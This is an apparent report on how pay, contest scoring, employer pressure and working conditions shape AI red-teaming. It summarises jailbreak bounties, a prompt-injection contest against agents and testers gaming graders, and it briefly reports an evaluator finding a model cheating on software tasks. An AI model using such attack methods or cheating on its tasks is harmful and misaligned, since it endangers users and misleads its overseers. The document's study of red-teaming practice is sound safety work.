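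| Scheme | What it rewards | What it neglects | How testers can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | Working the agreed hours | Whether the search succeeds | Working slowly or repeating routine attacks |
| Wage plus bonus | Whatever the bonus formula counts | Harms outside the formula | Raising the score without showing a real danger |
| Fixed price per finding | The number of valid findings | Severity | Splitting one flaw into several reports, or varying an easy attack |
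| Bounty priced by severity | Serious findings that fit the rules | Harms outside the rules | Exaggerating severity, or waiting for a higher price |
| Prize contest | Beating other entrants | Sharing, and work that doesn't affect the ranking | Tuning entries to the scoring rule and hiding methods |
| Points or recognition | Success that other people can see | Dull work and findings too dangerous to publish | Collecting easy points |

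### Many easy findings or one serious one

A fixed price per finding is simple to run, but it rewards testers for reporting easy findings instead of searching for serious flaws. Suppose an easy finding takes two hours, while a serious one takes 60 hours of searching with a 50% chance of success. If every valid finding pays $200, a tester earns $100 an hour from easy findings and an average of $1.67 an hour from searching for serious ones. The serious finding would have to pay $12,000 to match the easy work, and more for a tester who can't risk 60 unpaid hours. Paying for attempts, as Anthropic did with its 2022 crowdworkers, can be worse, because testers earn money even for a near-copy of an old attack.

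Paying per fault rather than per report can stop testers from splitting one fault into several reports. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff in Google's software bounty programme trace each report to the faults behind it and identify duplicates. This takes a lot of checking, since most reports lead to no fault that a product team needs to fix. Checking became harder in 2025, when people began using AI tools to write large numbers of worthless reports.

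Tracing a failure to its cause is also harder with a language model than with ordinary software. Two testers may use quite different wording to get a chatbot to give dangerous advice, and the developer may not know whether the same weakness explains both results. If the developer treats them as duplicates, testers lose their reason to look for a second route, but if it pays for both, they have a reason to submit small variations. The developer could check whether a repair that stops one attack also stops the other, but the testers would have to wait for the repair before being paid.

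### Three paid exercises

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes an online contest to make language models abandon their instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran through the company HackerOne to test classifiers, separate models that screen what users send to Anthropic's Claude model and what Claude sends back. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people hid instructions in material that AI agents would read.

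| | HackAPrompt | Anthropic's bounty | Contest on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Over 2,800, alone or in teams of up to four | 405 invited, about 183 active | Over 500 |
| What earned money | The highest total scores across ten challenges | Drawing out answers to ten forbidden questions | The highest scores, and the shortest successful prompt for each challenge |
| Money | $37,500 in prizes, including sponsors' credits | Up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 paid in total | $14,600 for the top seven, plus $200 per challenge |
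| Result | Entrants beat nine of the ten challenges | No report answered all ten questions | At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios compared with an automated attack |

Each of these exercises shows something about how people respond to payment rules. But the results don't show which scheme works best, because the exercises had different targets and their organisers counted success differently.

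### Scoring rules redirect the search

HackAPrompt's entrants could choose to attack ChatGPT, GPT-3 or FLAN-T5-XXL. The organisers doubled the score for beating ChatGPT, which had been the harder target in their own tests, and set aside a $2,000 prize for the best entry using FLAN-T5-XXL. ChatGPT received 49% of the practice prompts, FLAN 41% and GPT-3 10%. The organisers had expected most people to choose GPT-3, which was the default on the practice page and had fewer defences than ChatGPT.

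Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the bonus and the prize. They had no contest without those rewards for comparison, and some entrants said that FLAN was easier to fool in the early challenges. Still, the result suggests that an organiser can use money to direct testers to a particular system, and that testers will give less attention to anything without a bonus.

The contest also rewarded short prompts. The organisers scored each successful attack by subtracting the prompt's length in tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) from a large constant and multiplying the result by the challenge's difficulty. Rewarding short prompts made sense because successful attacks are often long, and one proposed defence is to limit the length of users' messages. Under the published formula, however, cutting a prompt from 500 tokens to 100 raised its score by only 0.4%. A worked example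 in the paper uses a smaller constant, which would make the gain about 4%.

Small differences like these matter when several teams have beaten the same nine challenges, because length may then decide who wins. The organisers saw entrants heavily shorten their attacks near the deadline, and some teams built tools that partly automated this. Those entrants were improving known attacks when they could have been looking for new kinds.

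A high score did not attract effort when people saw no chance of success. Nobody solved the tenth challenge, which allowed only emojis as input and may have been impossible. It drew relatively few attempts, and the organisers suspect that entrants gave up because they couldn't make gradual progress. A developer that offers a large bounty for a very secure system may have the same problem, and a lack of reports would then be weak evidence that the system is secure. Smaller payments for partial progress might keep people searching.

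Points without money can also direct effort, which may be why the 2023 DEF CON players concentrated on passwords. Public credit can be part of the reward too. Four HackAPrompt winners co-wrote the ten-author paper about the competition, and that credit could matter more to a young researcher than a few hundred dollars.

#### Cheap attempts make success rates misleading

When there is no penalty for failing, testers have reason to try prompts that probably won't work. On HackAPrompt's practice page, 7.7% of prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of those entered for the official ranking. The challenges were the same, but people experimented on the practice page and submitted mainly prompts they already knew would work.

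Nasr and colleagues warn that most submissions in their contest may have come from inexperienced entrants or from people who kept resubmitting attacks, perhaps with a script. If so, an attack success rate based on every submission would make the target look safer than it was. HackAPrompt limited official entries to 500 a day, which prevented the most extreme mass submission. Deducting a little from the score for each failed entry would discourage it further, but might also deter people from trying ideas that probably won't work.

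### Testers attack the grading too

Anthropic's bounty paid for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Its ten questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Graders scored each answer against a list of points that a version of the model without safeguards usually included, and counted the answer if it scored at least half as much as a typical one from that version. Anthropic paid more for reports that answered more of the questions.

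Testers submitted 113 reports. HackerOne's staff and the researchers set aside 28, mostly because they weren't applicable or attacked the wrong subject. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grading. Some replaced dangerous terms with vaguer ones and got technical answers about something related but much less useful to an attacker. Others got the model to give very long answers, which earned points through sheer volume.

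The testers needn't have been dishonest to do this. They were promised money for matching a list, and they found easy ways to match it. Gaming still makes the result harder to interpret. Some of the apparent successes were not dangerous, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they were. But testers also spent time working out how to satisfy the grader instead of attacking the safeguards, so the total hours overstate how thoroughly the safeguards were tested.

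The half-detail standard also gave testers no reason to improve an answer once it had passed. The researchers acknowledge that people might have found more powerful attacks with enough incentive. Further payments at, say, three-quarters and full detail would give testers a reason to keep improving their answers. Paying only for a complete universal jailbreak would target the main danger more directly. But nobody would have earned anything in this exercise, and testers might have kept their partial methods to themselves.

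An organiser can also make it harder to game the scoring. Anthropic normally let testers resubmit a report only once after telling them which answers had passed. Testers also had to supply the identification numbers of their messages, which let Anthropic check that the exchanges were real and rerun the grading on reports with at least two passing answers. In the contest on AI agents, human judges reviewed automated verdicts when entrants appealed. Appeals don't catch undeserved successes, because entrants don't contest verdicts in their favour, so Nasr and colleagues also checked the attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting the scoring.

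#### What success-only pay amounted to

Anthropic's $95,000 covered an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour, which is also the rate it paid freelancers in 2022. The published range of hours implies an average between $13 and $29 an hour.

A freelancer on $20 an hour knows what a week's work will bring in, while a bounty hunter might earn thousands or nothing. People with savings or another job can accept that risk more easily, so paying only for success may exclude some capable testers.

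Anthropic also surveyed testers about the hours they had worked, and designed the survey more carefully than the grading of answers. It paid $50 for each response and told testers that the amount did not depend on the number of hours they reported. This removed the obvious reason to exaggerate, though testers may still have misremembered their hours.

### Duplicates, secrecy and holding back

If a developer pays only the first person to report a flaw, testers have a reason to report quickly, which helps the developer but encourages hurried reports. They also have a reason to keep promising leads to themselves. If five equally fast testers pursue the same lead, each has a one-in-five chance of being paid, so a $10,000 bounty is worth $2,000 on average to each of them.

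Paying everyone who reports a flaw removes the race to report it first, but a finder can then share the flaw with friends so that they get paid too. Dividing one bounty among all the finders doesn't fully solve this. Two honest finders would get half each, but if one of them persuaded three friends to file the same report, that group would collect four fifths of the bounty. Paying the first finder in full and later ones a small sum for independent evidence would limit the gain from collusion.

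Ranking entrants in a contest rewards them for keeping an attack secret even after they have found it. HackAPrompt's teams had good reason to share methods internally, and some built tools to do so, but helping another team could lose them a prize. Members of a team of four still had a reason to leave work to the others, because they shared the winnings. The contest on AI agents let entrants "steal" the $200 prize for a challenge by finding a shorter prompt. An entrant who shows a rival a successful prompt may therefore lose the money to someone who only trims a few words.

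Organisers can reduce secrecy by recording who found an attack, paying that person, and then circulating the method so that others can build on it. A contest could do this in rounds, with prizes at the end of each. Entrants would still be secretive during a round, but the whole group would start the next one knowing more.

Testers may also withhold a finding from the developer. If someone can sell a jailbreak for $5,000 today and expects the price to reach $15,000 next month, waiting earns more on average if their chance of still being the first to report it is above one third. Waiting is riskier when more testers are searching, because another tester is more likely to report the jailbreak first. A developer can also discourage waiting by promising to pay the difference to anyone who reports before a price rise.

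Bounties that grow with each extra question answered create a milder version of the problem. A tester who can answer four of ten questions may keep working in private, hoping to reach eight. The developer gets a better report but learns of the weakness later. Paying early for the partial method, and again if the same person extends it, would avoid most of that delay.

### What developers offer bounties for

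AI developers' bounties still leave out many kinds of harm. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, lists the main programmes.

| Developer | What the programme covers or how people join |
|---|---|
| Google | Privacy and security attacks, including theft of a model's internal parameters and instructions hidden in its input |
| Microsoft | A separate bounty programme for AI |
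| OpenAI | Security flaws in ChatGPT and the interfaces that programmers use, with the firm Bugcrowd running the programme |
| Anthropic | Model safety, through HackerOne and by invitation only |

These programmes leave gaps, according to *FLARE-AI*. For example, a bounty for security flaws gives nobody a financial reason to look for bad medical advice. An invitation-only programme lets the developer screen people before showing them sensitive material, but it also excludes outsiders who have already found a problem. Anthropic kept using HackerOne for its next generation of classifiers, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026).

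Other organisers have offered bounties for finding bias. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) defines these as programmes that pay people outside the host organisation to identify and report biases in AI. Twitter ran an early one on how its software cropped pictures. Organisers of these programmes also have to decide whose judgement of unfairness to reward.

### What happens when the price goes up

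None of the AI exercises described here varied pay while keeping everything else the same. Feffer and colleagues' simulations couldn't test the effect of pay, because their attackers were AI models. The closest evidence comes from Google's bounties for ordinary software flaws.

In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 but left the reward for the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using records of 957 distinct flaws from 487 people. They also looked at two Google programmes that had not changed their rewards.

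The total number of flaws rose by about 37%, but the statistical tests did not clearly show that the higher rewards caused the rise. The evidence was stronger for flaws in the most sensitive systems, which rose by three a month, with a significant jump when the rewards changed. The programmes with unchanged rewards showed no significant rise in any type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Found per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after |
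|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 and 15.3 | $2,292 and $7,558 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 and 4.7 | $5,064 and $13,017 |

Google's monthly spending on flaws of high or critical severity rose from about $22,600 to $115,900, while the number found each month rose by about 5.5. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each additional flaw cost roughly $17,000. That is more than twice the new average reward, because Google also paid more for flaws that people would have reported anyway. It may still be less than the losses if a criminal found the flaw.

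In the same study, the number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and people already in the programme found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to the size of the bounty, while people who happen upon a flaw in ordinary use mostly don't. If AI testing works the same way, a larger bounty will attract specialists but few additional ordinary users, who may be the most likely to notice everyday harms.

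The comparison was not a randomised experiment, and something else may have changed in July 2024. Specialists may also have moved to Google from competitors whose rewards had stayed the same. If they did, raising rewards would have less effect if every developer did it at once than if one did it alone. If any finders knew about the higher rewards in advance and saved up their reports, that would also have exaggerated the increase in reports.

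Wang and colleagues cite randomised evidence from more routine work. In 2015, Ho and colleagues varied the bonuses offered to workers on Mechanical Turk and found that higher pay helped when workers believed that more effort would improve their results. That fits the neglect of HackAPrompt's emoji challenge, where effort seemed to produce no progress.

### A wage, a bonus and the threat of dismissal

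Clymer and colleagues combine several of these schemes in their 2025 example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Their hypothetical developer uses two groups of testers to estimate how much effort a malicious novice would need to get past its safeguards. Contractors receive a flat wage and a bonus for the risk they demonstrate. Participants in a bounty programme earn money only for getting the system to fulfil harmful requests. The developer also drops contractors who perform much worse than the others and doesn't let any contractor hold equity in the company.

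Contractors and bounty participants could make up for each other's weaknesses. A wage pays contractors through weeks when they find nothing, and the bonus gives them a reason to keep looking. The open bounty brings in people the developer would not have thought to hire, and costs little if they find nothing.

The bonus rewards getting more requests fulfilled in less time, and some of the surrounding rules make it harder to inflate:

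- If a tester's behaviour would have got a real user banned, the developer adds time to their record, so reckless attacks cost something.
- The developer updates its defences after every three fulfilled requests, or every 24 hours if that comes sooner. A tester therefore can't count on using one jailbreak to work through the whole list.
- Testers can submit answers for grading only at a limited rate, such as once every five minutes, which makes guessing at the grader slow.

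Clymer and colleagues also consider a heavy penalty for each wrong submission. This would be more realistic, because a criminal who follows incorrect instructions loses time. It would also discourage testers from submitting answers they were unsure about, so it is better suited to measuring the time and other resources an attacker needs than to finding unknown dangers.

#### Does dropping the weakest help?

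Clymer and colleagues argue that the threat of dismissal keeps contractors from becoming bored and motivates them to outperform their peers, but they offer no data on its effects. Dropping weak testers helps meet one requirement of the safety case, that testers be more capable on average than the attackers they represent. It is less clear whether it helps the developer find more flaws.

Testers' willingness to share methods depends on how the developer defines a weak performer. If it always drops the bottom tenth, a tester who helps a colleague could be overtaken and lose their job. If it drops only people who fall far behind, a strong tester could share a method with little personal risk. But every shared method raises the typical score, so those near the bottom would still have reason to keep their methods to themselves. The developer could credit the finder and then circulate the method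 itself. In a separate test of how quickly it can repair weaknesses, the hypothetical developer already gives other testers variations of a discovered jailbreak.

**Slow searches.** Suppose a difficult line of attack has a one-in-ten chance of producing a result in any week. A competent tester pursuing it has a 66% chance of finding nothing in four weeks, but only about a 6% chance in 26. Monthly dismissals would therefore remove many people for bad luck, and the others would learn to choose quicker targets. This conflicts with another part of the proposal, which lets testers spend months searching while the system is in use.

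A tester who is worried about losing their job has good reason to choose a known attack, which usually produces something to show, over a new one that may fail completely. Bounty participants don't face dismissal, so they may be more willing to experiment, but they aren't paid when an experiment fails.

Total scores can also hide what a low-scoring tester contributes. Three contractors might get 20, 18 and 5 requests fulfilled. If the second contractor's 18 were all among the first's 20, dropping the second would lose no findings. But if nobody else could get four of the third contractor's five requests fulfilled, dropping the third would lose four findings.

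The contest on AI agents suggests that this kind of contribution is common. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios in the comparison, and the best of them succeeded in 75%, or about 22. Other people succeeded in the remaining seven or so. Entrants did not put equal effort into each scenario, and the best of the three might have succeeded in more with extra time, but a developer that kept only its top scorer would probably still have missed several weaknesses.

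A tester's results also depend on how difficult the assignment is. In Anthropic's bounty, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question at the half-detail standard, but only four answered the hardest. A contractor assigned the hardest question would have looked weak beside a colleague assigned the easiest, whatever their abilities.

A fairer version of the rule would judge contractors over several months and compare them only with people working on similar targets. It would give extra credit for findings that nobody else made and for methods that helped colleagues succeed. Before dismissing anyone, a manager could read a sample of their unsuccessful attempts to help tell whether they had stopped trying or were pursuing a difficult idea.

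## How do employers' interests and working conditions affect what testers report?

Even a well-paid tester may work for a manager who would rather not hear about a serious flaw, because fixing it can delay a release and force engineers to redo months of work. The company also often decides whether the tester gets another contract, how much disturbing material they have to look at and whom they may talk to about it.

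Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China about these pressures for *Organization Matters*. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and through interviewees' referrals. They refined their questions after two trial interviews, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. The group included testers at technology companies and outsourcing firms, engineers who red-teamed alongside their main job, a product manager and five university researchers. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

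### Resistance, mediocrity and inertia

Ren, Cheon and Li describe three patterns in their interviews. One is "resistance", in which an organisation pushes back against a finding that would force an expensive change. Late testing makes this more likely. Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before public release, when any serious flaw could delay the launch.

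One tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. Another outsourced tester was on a team that got weather prediction software to invent disasters and made them entertaining, which the leaders thought might help promote the product on social media. But when the team also got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors linked to the AI, the leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not repair it.

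"Mediocrity" describes organisations that do just enough to avoid punishment. In the team of four that split up a list of keywords, discussions covered only the assigned words, and one member said they had no broader goal to discuss. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. This kind of test catches banned words but would miss a chatbot that politely gave a depressed teenager dangerous advice. An engineer at an online retailer explained such minimal testing by saying that her company didn't want to be the worst in the industry on AI safety but was content to be second worst, because regulators would probably target another company.

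"Inertia" means that testers find little because of habit or familiarity. A university researcher said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs along the same lines, so they try attacks the model is already defended against. The expert with the list of sensitive terms said a manager had told the testers to use their imaginations and skip any attack already described online, since the engineers would have fixed it. A red team should also check whether the engineers have fixed such attacks.

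In these accounts, managers influenced reports mostly by deciding when testing started, what testers could attack and when they had to stop, rather than by changing what testers had written. A report could therefore describe every finding accurately and still make the system look safer than it is. Readers could judge a report better if it gave the testing dates, listed the attacks managers had ruled out and explained why testing ended.

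Testers in the study were often in a weak position to object. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. When an intern and a senior engineer disagree about how serious a flaw is, the engineer has the advantage of rank and may also have a more dominant personality.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

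The interviews are good evidence that this kind of pressure exists, because people in several organisations described specific instances of it, but they can't show how common it is. When interviewees recommend their acquaintances, the sample may contain people with similar employers and complaints, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. The government keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation, but companies in other countries also face launch dates and expensive repairs.

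The study also gives only one side of each dispute. The leaders who stopped the attacks on the weather software may have wanted to hide the flaw or been alarmed that testers were switching off sensors. Testers with only a few months' experience could mistake an ordinary limit on a test's scope for interference. Ren, Cheon and Li did not compare what testers found with what reached decision-makers, so nobody can use the study to estimate how many findings never reached them.

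### Testers with a stake in the launch

A tester may also hold back without a manager telling them to, because a delayed launch would cost them money. Clymer and colleagues warn that red-teamers who own shares in the developer may avoid interfering with a release. They can do this without lying, for example by giving up after three attempts instead of ten, or by rating a severe flaw as moderate.

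Slow work by testers would be especially damaging in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which relies on how long testers take to get past the safeguards. If a tester takes 40 hours over something they could have done in 20, the safeguards look twice as strong as they are. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that contracted testers should hold no equity in the developer and should not otherwise stand to gain substantially from a release. They suggest this as a precaution and give no data on whether testers who own shares find less.

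Owning shares can give a tester a reason to report a flaw rather than stay silent. Suppose a tester owns $200,000 of shares, and reporting a severe flaw would delay the release and reduce their value by 2%, or $4,000. If the tester says nothing, the flaw might cause a scandal after release that reduces their value by 15%, or $30,000. If the chance of scandal is 10%, silence costs $3,000 on average, so a purely selfish tester would keep quiet, but at 20% it costs $6,000 and the same tester would report the flaw.

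A bonus for launching on time is a worse incentive than shares. If a tester will get $10,000 for an on-time launch, and reporting a flaw would cut the chance of launching on time from 90% to 50%, the report costs them $4,000 on average. Once the bonus is paid, the tester keeps it even if the flaw later causes a scandal. A company could delay the payment for a year and cancel it if a known flaw caused harm. But neither shares nor a delayed bonus would give testers a financial reason to care about harm to strangers that never costs the company anything.

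Testers without shares or bonuses still have other, less obvious interests. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers sometimes reward outside experts with prestige, free use of their models or job opportunities instead of money. An expert who hopes to be hired has a reason to be agreeable. Permanent employees are more secure, but they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from raising concerns in public. The essay's four authors work at Microsoft, which has its own red team, and they base their argument on earlier research, not new data.

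### Safeguards against pressure

The table lists four changes that could reduce these pressures. Clymer and colleagues propose the first, and Ren, Cheon and Li recommend earlier testing. Neither group tested its proposal, so the entries are inferences from the cases above.

| Safeguard | What it would change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No equity or launch bonus | Testers would not lose money when a release slips | They would still want to keep their job or get another contract |
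| Separate reporting line | The manager responsible for the launch could not end the test or edit its findings | Senior executives may want the launch just as much |
| Earlier testing | Repairs would be cheaper and threaten fewer deadlines | The released version may have new flaws |
| A duty to answer each finding | Managers would have to fix a flaw or give a reason for leaving it | They might discourage testers from recording flaws at all |

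#### Who can stop the test

A red team with a separate reporting line answers to somebody who isn't responsible for releasing the product. But the testers who felt pressure to let the defenders win and to stop attacking the weather software both worked for outsourcing firms, so they were already formally separate from the developer. An organiser therefore also needs to ask who can end a test early and who decides whether the testers get more work, and the same questions apply to outside evaluators.

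#### Starting earlier without getting too close

Engineers are more willing to change a design that they haven't finished, and red-teamers who arrive early are less likely to look like troublemakers. But early testing could also worsen inertia, because testers who spend a year with the developers may come to share their ideas about where the system is weak. One solution would be to have some testers work alongside the developers from the start and bring in others, who don't know the design, shortly before release. The company would have to leave enough time after the second test to act on the findings.

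#### Answering every finding

Gillespie and colleagues note that it isn't clear how often developers fix the problems that red teams find. This would be easier to track if a named manager had to state, for each finding, whether the company had fixed it, disputed it or accepted the risk, and why. Having to sign that statement would also make managers less likely to accept a risk carelessly. In the weather case, a manager would have had to write down that the company knew outsiders could pause the sensors and intended to release the software anyway.

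Managers who dislike answering findings could ask testers to "discuss it first" before writing anything down, so testers should be able to enter findings in the record themselves. Someone other than the tester should also be responsible for answering those findings. Several interviewees in *Organization Matters* were expected to propose repairs for the flaws they found, which may help the engineers but gives testers some reason to leave out problems they can't solve.

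Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer makes a related commitment. Before testing, it sets a level of risk above which it won't release the system. After release, it has about a month to act if the estimated risk starts rising towards that level. The developer therefore decides how it will respond before it knows which findings will be inconvenient. However, the commitment applies to the estimated total risk, so the developer could keep it and still ignore a finding that made little difference to the total.

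### What the work does to testers

Red-teamers may spend their days reading hateful, violent or sexual material, and unlike most people who review it, they also have to produce it. Kim and colleagues made the best measurements of the immediate effects. They gave 20 South Korean testers psychological questionnaires before and after the testers spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots insult graduates like themselves.

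| Measure | Change after the session | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

An effect size of 1 is large and means that the average change equalled the standard deviation of the individual changes. The fall in regard for the group is the least certain of these results. It was barely statistically significant, and with ten measures tested, one borderline result could easily be chance. Five of the 20 testers reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One described a pounding heart, and others felt ashamed or began to fear for their own future.

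The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from doing any difficult task for 45 minutes. Its design also doesn't separate the effect of writing the attacks from that of reading the insults. None of the testers reported lasting distress, but the researchers had turned away applicants with signs of trauma, given everyone a break with a guided meditation and offered free counselling, protections that an ordinary crowdworker may lack entirely.

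#### Playing the abuser

Pretending to be an abuser may itself harm red-teamers. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming differs from content moderation, the job of reviewing what people post online, because a red-teamer has to think like a racist or a trafficker and then persuade the model to cooperate. They compared red-teamers with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, and looked at how each profession protects its members, but collected no new data.

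Part of their evidence is a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real, and still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker but still present when participants communicated with the character only by text. This makes it plausible that attacking a chatbot is stressful even though no person gets hurt, but it is little evidence about lasting illness.

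Pendse and colleagues also cite a study in which Zhang and colleagues interviewed red-teamers. Some reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and those who were better at the job felt worse about themselves. Anthropic's crowdworkers were in a good mood, but most of them spent only a few hours on the task, so their mood is a poor guide to how someone feels after a year of full-time red-teaming.

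Many of the protections that Pendse and colleagues suggest are cheap. Actors use short routines to step out of a role, and red-teamers could similarly use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it at the end of each session. Managers could mix disturbing assignments with other work, as some social work agencies are advised to do with difficult cases. They could also tell testers which safety features resulted from their findings, which would be easy if the company already had to respond to every finding. Pendse and colleagues took these ideas from other professions and did not test them on red-teamers.

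#### Contracts and silence

Short contracts can leave testers without health insurance or other help from an employer. Pendse and colleagues describe a contracted content moderator who had to ask permanent employees for money to see her psychiatrist. Most of the companies studied in *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said staff had to look after their own mental health.

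Managers may also shift the work to people who are less likely to refuse it. One of the two women in the study said the team that tested for AI-generated pornography was originally mostly men. Some men who were uncomfortable with the material moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to quit. If this one person's account of one company is accurate, the company was using a tester's willingness to stay as a sign that the work wasn't hurting her.

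Confidentiality agreements can keep testers from talking to the people best able to understand them. In one survey of content moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, while those who used mental health services were not significantly better off. People who feel worse are more likely to seek therapy, so the survey doesn't show that therapy fails, but it is a reason not to rely on a counselling hotline alone. Pendse and colleagues observe that confidentiality agreements usually cover the weaknesses testers discover, and may not cover how the work made them feel. An employer could state in the contract that testers may discuss their experiences with red-teamers at other companies, as long as they leave out the technical details.

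The same agreements directly limit reporting. If a manager ignores a dangerous finding, a tester who can't speak to anyone outside the company can do little except complain to the same manager or resign.

Employers have an incentive not to measure this harm. Gillespie and colleagues point out that a company that monitors its testers' wellbeing may find evidence that increases its legal liability, and that testers may see the monitoring as surveillance. They also criticise organisers who conclude that an event was safe because nobody used the on-call therapists. People may avoid a therapist because of stigma, or because they don't realise they need help.

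### Warning crowdworkers about the risks

Crowdworkers usually learn what a task involves from a short description written by its designer. For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 of these designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities. All but one were in the United States. Most had designed tasks in which workers label data, and nine had asked workers to attack a model. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers asked each designer to describe one sensitive task in detail.

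The designers had no common standard for warning workers. One assumed that crowdworkers were used to the internet and would see nothing new, while another reviewed the material with colleagues to agree on how much was acceptable. Some thought an accurate description was warning enough. One put words such as "toxicity" in the keyword field, some mentioned "sensitive" material without saying what it was, and a few named the content or the feelings it might cause.

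Their ways of checking for harm afterwards were just as varied. One designer received a comment from a worker who said a task had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. Another had stopped asking for comments, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints. A third told workers that they could leave at any time without a penalty, but anyone who left early lost their pay, so the longer someone had worked, the more work would go unpaid if they left. Kim and colleagues promised their testers full payment even if they stopped, and one of the 20 stopped ten minutes early.

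Many designers saw a trade-off between warning workers and getting good data. A detailed warning may put people off or change how they approach the task. If it mainly deters people who have been hurt by a form of abuse, the organiser may lose those best able to recognise it. But one designer thought that clear information made workers more interested in the task and less likely to guess. These are opinions, and the study did not compare results with and without warnings.

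In a companion study, *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Yang and colleagues held individual design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and three representatives of crowdwork platforms. The three groups disagreed about how organisers should communicate risk, how specific a warning should be, and how much control workers and designers should each have. An organiser who writes a warning without consulting workers may therefore leave out what workers most want to know. Showing a mild example and letting workers ask for more detail might suit people who want different amounts of information.

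### Does distress make the findings worse?

The harm to testers is better established than any effect on their work. Kim and colleagues measured a rise in distress, and more lasting problems have been reported in interviews. Pendse and colleagues suggest that protecting testers' mental health could also help them devise more inventive attacks. They cite research that persistent, uncontrollable stress can reduce creativity, but acknowledge that the question still needs to be studied.

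The limited evidence on how distress affects testers' work is mixed. Kim and colleagues' testers became more distressed but also got better at the task. Many struggled at first, then improved quickly after their first success, and 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short. This suggests that distress doesn't immediately stop people from finding failures, though the researchers didn't test whether calmer people would have found more. But one designer in Qian and colleagues' study noticed more short, vague answers when workers hadn't been adequately warned. The workers may have been upset, or just less interested in a task they hadn't expected.

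Long exposure to the material could lower the quality of testing in ways that a 45-minute session wouldn't reveal. Testers might avoid the subjects they find hardest, leaving gaps in the team's coverage. Experienced people might leave, as some of the men on the pornography team did. Testers may also grow less sensitive over time, as Pendse and colleagues report that content moderators do. A red-teamer who has read a thousand violent replies may rate the next one as mild when a newcomer would find it alarming.

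A developer could check for this last effect without waiting for a large study. It could choose 50 old outputs of varying severity, mix a few into each reviewer's normal work every month, and see whether the same outputs receive lower ratings over the year. Ratings might also fall because reviewers had learned to apply the rules better, so the developer would need to compare their ratings with those of new reviewers with the same training. To find out whether breaks from disturbing material help, it could randomly assign some reviewers to alternate between disturbing and ordinary material, and leave the others on their usual schedule.

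## Are outside and embedded evaluators better placed to report bad news?

An outside evaluator has no launch bonus to lose, unlike a developer's own staff, and can sometimes publish its findings. But the developer still has to give it access, and often controls what the evaluator's staff may see and how much the public may read.

Evaluators can publish bad news even when the developer has to approve the text. In June 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the summary first. It still reported that METR had detected a higher rate of cheating on its software tasks than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. But a reader can't tell whether other findings were removed during the review, or whether METR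 left something out because it expected an objection.

### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator's independence depends on who selects and pays the evaluator, who grants access, who controls publication, and whether the evaluator has other business with the developer. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. This gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks. Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from a developer, and thinks the developer is 90% likely to renew the contract after a mild report but only 60% likely after a harsh one. The harsh report would cost the firm an average of $600,000 in renewal income, even though this year's fee doesn't depend on the findings.

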